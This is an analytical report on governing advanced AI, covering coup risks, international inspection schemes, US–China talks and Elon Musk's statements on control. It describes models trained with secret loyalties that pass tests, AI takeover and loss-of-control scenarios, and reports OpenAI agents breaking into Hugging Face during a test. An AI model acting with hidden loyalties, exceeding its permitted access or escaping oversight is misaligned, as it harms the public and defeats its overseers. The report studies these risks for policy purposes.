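It also does not accept Aschenbrenner's view that a single project is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is enough revenue to support two projects. A government could also keep any leader from getting too far ahead, for example by requiring it to sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. That would keep more developers in the race, but every buyer would be another possible source of a leak.

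Whether to support a single project depends partly on how likely an AI takeover is. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater might accept more concentration of power to reduce it.

### How AI could make a coup easier

A dictator today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out decisions, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Aschenbrenner relies on this when he cites generals who reject illegal orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could weaken this protection, because a small group could replace people who might refuse with AI systems that would not.

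"AI-Enabled Coups" focuses on systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It identifies three ways such systems would make a coup easier.

Leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal to them personally. For example, a president could command an army of drones that obeys any order, with no generals who could object.

Someone could also give a model a secret loyalty. An engineer might train it to behave normally in every test but help one conspirator when the chance came. If the army and the police later used that model, they would be relying on a system that served the conspirator without knowing it.

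A few insiders could also have better AI than everyone else. A head of government with sole access to AI that is superhuman at strategy and hacking could use it to gain power step by step before anyone recognised a coup. Insiders can get this advantage because their project is far ahead of the others, or because they control access within it. Having several projects helps only with the first cause.

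In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson described three routes to a coup. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on the office. A national project seems most dangerous on the third route, because it would give the leader both the state's authority and its best AI. The second route is the obvious worry with private companies, and it is close to Aschenbrenner's fear about chief executives.

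Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup, and warns that it could happen even in established democracies. A government-led project would put all three in one organisation. They might check one another, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but they would need less help from outsiders if they decided to stage a coup together.

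Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their models for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their models with several outside groups. They also recommend that governments supervise these projects and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. A single national supplier would make buying from several providers impossible. Secrecy would also make audits harder. METR can publish findings about Anthropic without the company's approval, but a classified project would probably not allow that.

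Aschenbrenner also worries about secrecy. He notes that even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials. Confirmation would give senators a say in who is appointed. They would still need to know what the project had built, and have a way to intervene if the president and the project's leaders later abused it.

### A numerical illustration

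The choice between one project and several can be reduced to a small calculation. The percentages in it are invented.

Suppose that five developers work independently and each has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Now suppose that a single government project has a 3 per cent chance of an accident. This is more than any one developer's risk, perhaps because the project works with more powerful models. It also has a chance that its leaders will abuse it to seize power. With a 5 per cent risk of abuse, independent of the accident risk, the total is

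1 − 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 7.9%

| Arrangement | Risk of accident | Risk of abuse | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, 2% each | 9.6% | Left out | 9.6% |
| One project, less abuse | 3% | 5% | 7.9% |
| One project, more abuse | 3% | 10% | 12.7% |

The single project is safer in the second row and more dangerous in the third. The two arrangements are equally safe when the risk of abuse is about 6.8 per cent, because 0.97 × (1 − 0.068) is about 0.98⁵.

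Nobody knows any of these inputs, and there is no record from which to estimate them, because no developer has caused a disaster on this scale and no state has run such a project. The calculation also omits many factors, and including some of them can reverse the answer.

The five developers may not fail independently. They hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar training methods, so they could all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, either all of them fail or none does. Their combined risk is then only 2 per cent, and the government project is more dangerous even if nobody ever abuses it.

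Private companies can abuse AI as well. If each of the five also had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, their combined risk would rise to about 14 per cent. The single project would then be safer if its own risk of abuse were below about 11.4 per cent.

The example also holds the 2 per cent fixed, whereas in the race model it would depend on how many rivals a developer had and how much it feared losing to them. The example leaves out foreign projects, sabotage and stolen models, any of which could change the risks on both sides.

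Finally, the calculation treats an accident and a seizure of power as equally bad. People can recover from some dictatorships, but an accident that killed everyone would be permanent. Someone who considered the accident ten times as bad would still prefer the single project if its risk of abuse were 60 per cent, but might not if they expected the dictatorship to be permanent too because its AI forces would never rebel.

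## International bodies and the US–China talks

A national AI project would exclude every other country, including some that could sabotage it. The alternative is to have an international body inspect frontier models built by others or build its own, but governments have so far agreed to little more than talks.

### The proposal for an atomic agency

In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would answer to this international authority, which could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released and secured their models. Companies could first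 follow such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them. Models below the threshold would need no licence or audit.

The three expected superintelligence to make the world much better and did not want to stop it. They thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres also supported an agency like the IAEA that year, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft treaty to limit the computation used in training.

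Altman has since repeated the comparison in less detail. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, he said an international agency should make sure the most powerful systems get reasonable safety tests. He preferred an agency to detailed laws because he expected the laws to be out of date within a year. In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", although the agency he proposed in 2023 could have restricted releases. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate AI internationally and respond quickly to changing circumstances.

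### What inspectors would have to check

Under the IAEA's system, countries declare what nuclear material they have and where they keep it. Inspectors compare each country's records with what they find, take samples, and install seals and cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If it finds a breach, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

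An AI agency could ask countries to declare their AI chips and large training runs. Chips resemble nuclear material in some useful ways, since they are expensive, a developer needs thousands of them, and few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a coalition of states could track new chips from the factory and find existing ones through sales records, electricity consumption, spies and whistleblowers. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

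Their plan bans training runs above 10^24 operations. It also bans anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and together can perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. If a training run used half of that capacity, reaching the limit would take

10^24 ÷ (0.5 × 1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 1.27 × 10^8 seconds

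or about four years. Someone who wanted to break the limit in secret would need far more chips, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding.

The limit would not stay meaningful for long, because better methods let developers reach the same AI capability with less computation. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, is as dangerous now as it was in 1957. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would be 1/81 of today's figure after four years, and the same small cluster could do the four-year job in about 18 days. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better methods as well as chips, which is far more intrusive than tracking uranium.

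It is also harder to tell how people are using chips. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, so Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. Chips that can securely report their own use are still at an early stage. Anyone with access to a finished model can also copy it, which is impossible with plutonium.

Counting computation would not reveal whether a model was under control either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, an inspector who checked only the number of chips would have noticed nothing wrong. An agency concerned with such incidents would need people to examine the models and their logs, as embedded evaluators do.

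The nuclear comparison is weakest on who gets inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons but not in the five it recognises as nuclear powers. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China first, because they have most of the leading developers. Both can also veto Security Council sanctions against them. Cold War treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union are a better precedent, because each side let the other inspect its missile bases. But those inspectors counted missiles, which are easier to recognise than a forbidden training run.

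### The positions at the United Nations

The US government rejects this kind of agency. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". A day earlier, though, Trump had told the General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to check compliance.

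China wants a larger role for international institutions. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the Chinese government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit in South Korea that November. China said the organization would help countries cooperate on innovation, widen access for developing countries, and better coordinate national rules and standards. Governments can accept these aims much more easily than foreign inspectors in their laboratories, so the proposal does not show that China would submit to an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

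In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that deal only with non-military uses of AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts that will publish annual assessments, and the other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither has the power to inspect or stop anything, and the panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The United States still objected, and was one of two countries to vote against the panel's membership in February 2026, when 117 voted in favour.

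Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Security Council on AI on 23 September 2026, 11 days after Amodei called for governments to cooperate on the pace of development. Unlike the panel and the dialogue, the Council can order binding sanctions, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoes them.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The White House announced a dialogue with China two days after the briefing. Trump and Xi had already agreed in Beijing in May to start one, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At the time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

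*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts on the September agreement. The texts are almost identical, and both provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House uses Trump's name for AI, "super intelligence", while China's State Council uses the usual name. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council expected it "in November".

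Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry was more guarded, saying it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement "firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to agree to new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His wish to keep that lead could limit what American officials share about testing. The tests the National Security Agency uses to select models for screening are also classified.

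A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each country would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

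The United States has no general federal duty of that kind. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's network, the US government might learn of it only if the developer chose to report it or the Chinese government complained.

Triolo suggests an alert whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would count under Triolo's rule if the target were in the United States or China, but might not under the narrower threshold Chan expects, because it caused no such shutdown. A low threshold would produce many alerts and reveal a good deal about each country's developers, while a high one might delay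 the first alert until after the damage had occurred.

Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese military network by accident, promptly admitting the mistake might prevent retaliation, but the Chinese government would still have to decide whether to believe it. Sisson says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

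No published account confirms that the exchange due by November took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that they announced no major breakthrough. The published accounts describe a conversation between the leaders and don't mention a session in which officials compared tests or set up the channel. The meeting may have satisfied the deadline politically, but it is weak evidence that the dialogue's technical work has begun.

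According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account describes a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement, and does not mention the military.

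Even Bessent's version leaves room for disagreement. A rule requiring a human to take part in any military decision would prevent a ship from firing automatically at an incoming missile, while a rule limited to major actions might allow it. Neither government has described how it would check whether the other's drones had waited for a person's approval. Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

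The two governments are still in dispute over chips. Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He still considers the talks a useful way for both sides to understand the risks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

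### Two designs for a stronger body

Researchers have drafted far more ambitious arrangements in case governments become more worried. The MIRI draft would halt the development of more capable general AI. The philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought proposes that a group of countries build AGI together, in an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites.

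| | MIRI's draft agreement | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades | Build AGI, and eventually superintelligence, in one project |
| Membership | Aims to include every country | Nine founding countries; other countries and large companies can buy shares |
| Votes | The United States and China must agree | The United States has 52%; major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders |
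| Terms for outsiders | No access to AI chips that could be used to build superintelligence without supervision | Benefits for countries that stop training frontier models; exclusion from AI trade for the rest |
| Last resort | Sabotage or military strikes | Kill switches in the project's data centres |

### A treaty to halt development

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its limits are deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would produce such an AI. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. This would rule out a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 whose training took about four times that limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods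 on an approved list. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

A technical body would run the inspections and could tighten or loosen the limits for 30 days in an emergency. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would make the important decisions by consensus. Other countries could join the treaty and suggest amendments, but the two Council members could change its terms without their consent. A country that disliked the changes could leave only after giving 12 months' notice and surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

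Scher and colleagues defend this as a reflection of where power lies. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. They think the two countries could persuade or pressure most others to join.

The agreement has a serious weakness in dealing with the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. If American intelligence found a suspicious data centre in China, Washington could ask for a challenge inspection, and China would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council approving it. But China sits on the Council and could refuse approval. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless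 three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

China could also block a Council finding that it had broken the treaty. The United States would still have its own intelligence and all the technical body's data. If it considered the evidence credible, the treaty would let it act alone, starting with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotaging or bombing the data centre. Members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. A nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that promise after a strike on its territory, especially if it denied breaking the treaty.

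Scher and colleagues expect the threat to work because both governments would understand that a superintelligence built by anyone could kill everyone. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat. But Trump calls warnings about AI a hoax, and a treaty that is safe only while both leaders fear superintelligence could become dangerous when one leaves office. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist today, and suggest building up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. A working incident channel could be one such measure.

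The draft would also require governments to monitor AI researchers through interviews, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this monitoring feasible. They accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

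The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also objects that the book gives much less support for its claims that a treaty is the best way to prevent this and that countries must adopt it now. Scher and colleagues do more to defend the timing. They argue that with each year of delay, more chips spread around the world and governments have more time to build secret facilities. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one.

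### A jointly owned project

The United States could have built a satellite network alone in the early 1960s, but it chose to share one with other countries, mainly to win influence in the Cold War and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, presents this as evidence that a leading country may accept partners even when it does not need their technology.

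The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. Members put in money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and access to the inventions. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent at first and guaranteed it a majority, but major decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. If members could not agree on a budget or a launch within 60 days, the extra votes required fell to 8.5 per cent.

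The interim terms also helped the members agree quickly. The Europeans accepted temporary American control in return for a promise to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent. Intelsat reached every continent in 1969, five years after its founding.

MacAskill turned the model into a concrete proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress in which he expects many details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The five English-speaking countries already share intelligence, and the others are important to chip production. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt,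 while members would ban frontier training outside the project.

The United States could win most votes alone. For major decisions, such as what goals to train into the models or whether to release them, it would also need five of the other eight founders. The two-thirds share of the votes is a less certain check. The American shares and those of the other founders together make up 67 per cent of the total, just enough. But companies could buy up to 23 per cent, and their shares carry no votes. If they bought all of it, and only voting shares counted, the American share would be

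52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

which is enough without anybody else. The separate count of founders would then be the only real limit on American power.

Half the data centres would be on American soil, so the United States might be able to take over the project regardless of the votes. MacAskill would therefore give every founder access to kill switches. If it proves technically possible, he would also encrypt the models' parameters so that unlocking them required the agreement of six of the nine founders. Neither measure would help much if American staff had already copied an unlocked model to machines outside the project. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether any mechanism could hold a member to its promises once that member had a decisive advantage.

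The strongest objection to the plan is that China would probably reject the terms offered for giving up the race. China could join and buy shares, but MacAskill assumes the United States would not allow it to be a founder. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder either, to make Chinese membership more likely. If China did not join but stopped training frontier models, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some free shares.

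MacAskill reserves only 10 per cent of the shares for countries that keep to the rules, half divided equally among them and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 per cent, against 52 per cent for the United States. In return, it would have to trust a group of American allies with the most powerful technology in the world. If it refused, it would face a better-funded rival and exclusion from AI trade, and might respond with the kind of sabotage Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues predict against an American project.

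MacAskill accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict, and he also worries about bureaucracy and concentration of power. He tentatively prefers the plan because he thinks the realistic alternatives are worse. His argument is strongest when the alternative is a purely American project, in which China would get no shares and no other country would have access to the kill switch. It is less convincing when the alternative is well-regulated private companies, which would race one another but would not give one government most of the votes over the world's best AI.

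## Elon Musk's position and the "control matters" remark

The remark "control matters", attributed to Elon Musk, cannot be traced to a post or recording, so it is not evidence of his views. Many of his other statements have a date and a source. Over twelve years Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has asked for public oversight of AI, signed a call to pause its development, helped found OpenAI, founded a rival to it, and come to believe that people will lose control of superintelligence no matter who builds it.

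### From public oversight to a company of his own

Musk began by asking governments to act. At a symposium in October 2014, he said AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind and that he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). In July 2017, he told American state governors that AI was the greatest risk facing civilisation (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*) and asked for rules before a disaster instead of after one. A few weeks later, Korosec (2017) reported a more modest request in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, that governments study the technology.

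Musk's reason for founding AI companies has stayed much the same. He now says he created OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google, which then had a near-monopoly. By 2023 he saw OpenAI as part of the problem. That May, he told CNBC that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, might be more in control than OpenAI's leaders realised, Fortune (2023) reports. He wanted a third serious competitor to Google and the OpenAI–Microsoft alliance, and launched xAI in July. Less than four months earlier, he had signed an open letter asking developers to pause work on their largest models. In September he told senators in Washington that AI could do great good or destroy civilisation, according to Edgerton (2023) in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*.

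A third competitor makes it harder for one company to dominate, but in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team to the race usually raises the risk of disaster.

### Votes, a lawsuit and a data centre

Musk has also sought more voting power at Tesla. In January 2024 he held about 13 per cent of the company and said he was uncomfortable expanding its work on AI and robotics unless he had 25 per cent of the votes. He wrote in a post that 25 per cent would make him influential, but that shareholders could still override him if twice as many voted against him as for him (quoted in DailyAI's *Elon Musk would seek greater control of Tesla before advancing AI* (2024)).

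His arithmetic is right if every share votes. The others would hold 75 per cent and would need 50 to match his side, which is two-thirds of their votes:

50 ÷ 75 ≈ 67%

With Musk at 13 per cent, the other shareholders would need only about 57 per cent of their own votes (50 ÷ 87) to reach half of the total. So he was asking for a larger margin of safety, not a majority. In an interview broadcast in October 2026 he went further, saying that he needs enough votes in his companies to stay in charge of them, according to The News International's *Elon Musk discusses AI, robots, and a million-times-larger economy in new podcast*.

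The lawsuit against OpenAI grew out of an older fight over control. Musk left OpenAI after a power struggle with Sam Altman over its control and direction (Fortune (2023)). In a September 2017 email that the litigation made public, co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned Musk that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. Musk had told his co-founders he did not want that, but Sutskever thought his conduct in the negotiations suggested otherwise.

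Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He objected that the nonprofit he had funded, which was supposed to publish its work and belong to the world, had become a closed, profit-making company worth $800 billion. As the trial opened in late April 2026, Axios reported on 27 April that OpenAI was loosening its ties to Microsoft. Musk lost in May, and Altman still runs OpenAI.

That month SpaceX agreed to supply computing capacity to Anthropic, another of Musk's rivals. Musk wrote on X that his company "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) notes that the press release did not mention this condition and that it may not be in the contract. Musk's claim resembles Anthropic's position against the Pentagon, since in both cases a supplier decides which uses it will support. But Anthropic could not switch off Claude Gov after delivering it, whereas the owner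 of a data centre can cut the power.

In July, an X user suggested that Musk could use this dependence to cripple Anthropic. Musk replied, "That's not my style," and pointed out that Tesla had opened its charging network to competitors (eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*). Anthropic would need a firmer assurance than this if it ever disagreed with him about what counts as harming humanity.

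### Rivals as examiners

Musk set out his current view most fully in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). He expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years and to be far beyond it by 2036. He said people were unlikely to still be in control then, just as chimpanzees would not be in charge of creatures so much cleverer than they are. He called it an exercise in vanity to imagine that he could control such a system himself.

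The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded Musk that a year earlier he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Musk said the risk was not zero and did not offer a new figure. He said he could not stop AI even if he wanted to. He also said he sometimes thinks people should not press a stop button even if one existed, because the most likely result of AI is abundance for everyone.

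Musk still wanted some precautions immediately. The leading developers would hold a call every week or few weeks to discuss safety. Before releasing a much more capable model, a developer would give its competitors a week or two to test it through its API. If they found a danger and the developer did nothing about it, they would tell the government, which could restrict the release. Musk thought Chinese developers should probably take part too. He also thought that only the American and Chinese governments have the power to act on such a warning.

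Musk doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can tell whether a model is safe to release. He thinks competitors can, and that they have every reason to speak up. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, quotes him as saying that they "can keep each other honest". He now wants governments to act last, although in 2014 and 2017 he wanted them to act early.

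His example was Claude Fable 5, where Amazon found the weakness and alerted the White House. The case supports his view on who finds problems, but it offers less support on who can settle them, because Anthropic and the officials never agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. When a developer and a rival disagree about a danger, somebody else has to decide who is right, and Musk's scheme leaves that decision to the officials he considers unqualified.

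The incentives may not work as well as Musk thinks either. A competitor gains when a rival's release is delayed, so it has a reason to exaggerate the problems it finds. Companies that examine each other every few months might also learn to go easy on one another. When Minton Beddoes suggested that Altman might suspect Musk of wanting to steal his ideas, Musk answered that a rival would only test the model, not receive a copy. But a company can distil a model from its answers alone, and it can collect a great many in a week of access.

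Musk compared the scheme to the Motion Picture Association, which rates films for the American industry. But the association's raters are parents from outside the business, not rival studios. Embedded evaluators such as METR are a closer match.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not show each other unreleased models. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that xAI is not a member.

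Musk recorded the interview on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. A review that starts a week or two before release would not have covered the internal prototype involved in the intrusion.

### What he said, and how well it is documented

Musk reportedly told the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX bought for $60 billion in August, that SpaceX has to build AI first because AI will escape human control. Critics attack him for this statement more often than for any other. Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* attributes the account to The Information, which relied on five unnamed insiders. No recording has appeared. The insiders also said Musk told the staff that Grok, his company's chatbot, had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. Vesti.bg's *Мъск* adds that more than 1,000 employees were listening and that he promised to build up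 the world's largest stock of AI chips. He was rallying a new workforce and may have explained his reasons less carefully than he would in an interview.

The first half of the reported argument matches what Musk has said on the record. In *The Builders*, a podcast by his biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk said that if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence, "it's hard to imagine humans being in control", and added, "So I hope the AI is nice to us." Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) reproduces both remarks.

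Musk recorded that podcast on 6 August, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01, but it came out on 20 October. Some weeks before its release, he endorsed Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development with the words "Dario is right". The podcast was therefore recorded before the endorsement, and its later release does not show that he changed his mind. In his very short endorsement, Musk did not specify which of Amodei's three proposed steps he would take at his own company.

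| When he said it | Occasion | What he said about control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2026 | Interview with The Economist, published 23 July | People are unlikely to be in control in ten years; rivals should test each other's models | Recording |
| 6 August | Isaacson's podcast, broadcast 20 October | Human control is hard to imagine if digital intelligence is a million times greater | Recording |
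| About 15 August | Talk to Cursor staff | AI will escape human control, so SpaceX must build it first | Second-hand, from five unnamed people |
| September | Response to Amodei's essay | "Dario is right" | His own post |
| 19 October | Post on X | Superintelligent AI will be so persuasive that many people, perhaps including him, will succumb | His own post |
| 22 November | Post on X | Superintelligence has arrived | His own post |
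| Published 1 December | Interview with the magazine Tablet | Giving AI American values "will make a difference" | Recording |

On 26 November, Amodei denied that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Musk reposted the denial with the comment "Interesting" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

### The argument for building first

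Musk's reported reasoning at Cursor has three parts. People cannot control superintelligence. Somebody will build it anyway. Therefore his company should build it first.

Musk bases his claim about control mainly on a comparison between humans facing a more intelligent AI and chimpanzees facing humans. The comparison has some force, since nobody has shown how a less intelligent party could reliably direct a far more intelligent one. But AI developers design their models, choose what the models learn and test them before release, whereas chimpanzees did none of this with humans.

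The comparison is also less comforting than Musk makes it sound. He told Isaacson that a superintelligence might leave people alone, much as people mostly leave chimpanzees alone in the forest. Chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people, most of whom have nothing against them, hunt them and clear their forests.

His forecast is also hard to test. Two Russian experts interviewed in RTVI's *«А как быть с дефицитом ресурсов?»* object that nobody can measure the sum of human intelligence, so nobody could say when AI had passed it. One of them, Alexei Lukatsky, would accept a narrower prediction, that AI systems could outperform almost any individual at a very wide range of intellectual work by the early 2030s. That would be a huge change, but it would not by itself put people in the position of chimpanzees.

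Musk's post of 22 November was a reply to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. An Anthropic researcher had just announced that he and Claude had proved it. The day before, Musk had credited the proof to superintelligence (El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026)). Yann LeCun answered that AI still cannot drive a car everywhere without human help. If Musk is right, Anthropic built superintelligence before he did and can still switch it off, so the kind that escapes control must be something stronger.

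Musk's claim that somebody will build superintelligence anyway is true in the sense he gave it in July, which is that he cannot stop it alone. But the two governments he named could restrict a release, and together they could probably slow the rest of the industry too. His own history also complicates the claim. He told The Economist that he founded OpenAI to balance Google, that Anthropic then grew out of OpenAI, and that this unintentionally sped up progress. He concluded that all roads lead to acceleration. One could equally conclude that founding another AI company speeds up AI development.

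Even if both claims are true, it does not follow that Musk should build first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it should matter who builds an AI that nobody will be able to control. The argument also needs the premise that the builder's early choices shape what the system values after people can no longer correct it. Similarly, a child's upbringing may still have an effect after the parents can no longer control the child.

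Landymore writes that Musk did not argue this, which seems fair to the leaked talk, but Musk has come close elsewhere. He told The Economist that people should try to make sure AI has good values and cares about humanity. In an edited Chinese translation of the Isaacson interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he says that taking part might give his company a practical way to adjust and correct the underlying models, which a spectator would not have. He was most direct in the Tablet interview, where he said he wants to give AI American values such as freedom of thought, self-expression and reward by merit, which he likes but admits "are not worldwide" (Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026)).

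Musk most wants AI to be truth-seeking and curious. He supports truth-seeking with an example from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer, HAL 9000, has orders to take the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them. In Musk's reading, HAL reconciles the two orders by deciding to kill the astronauts and deliver their bodies. He infers that training a model to accept contradictions could lead it to do something similar. He supports curiosity by arguing that an AI fascinated by the universe would want to see what people do next, and so would rather keep them around.

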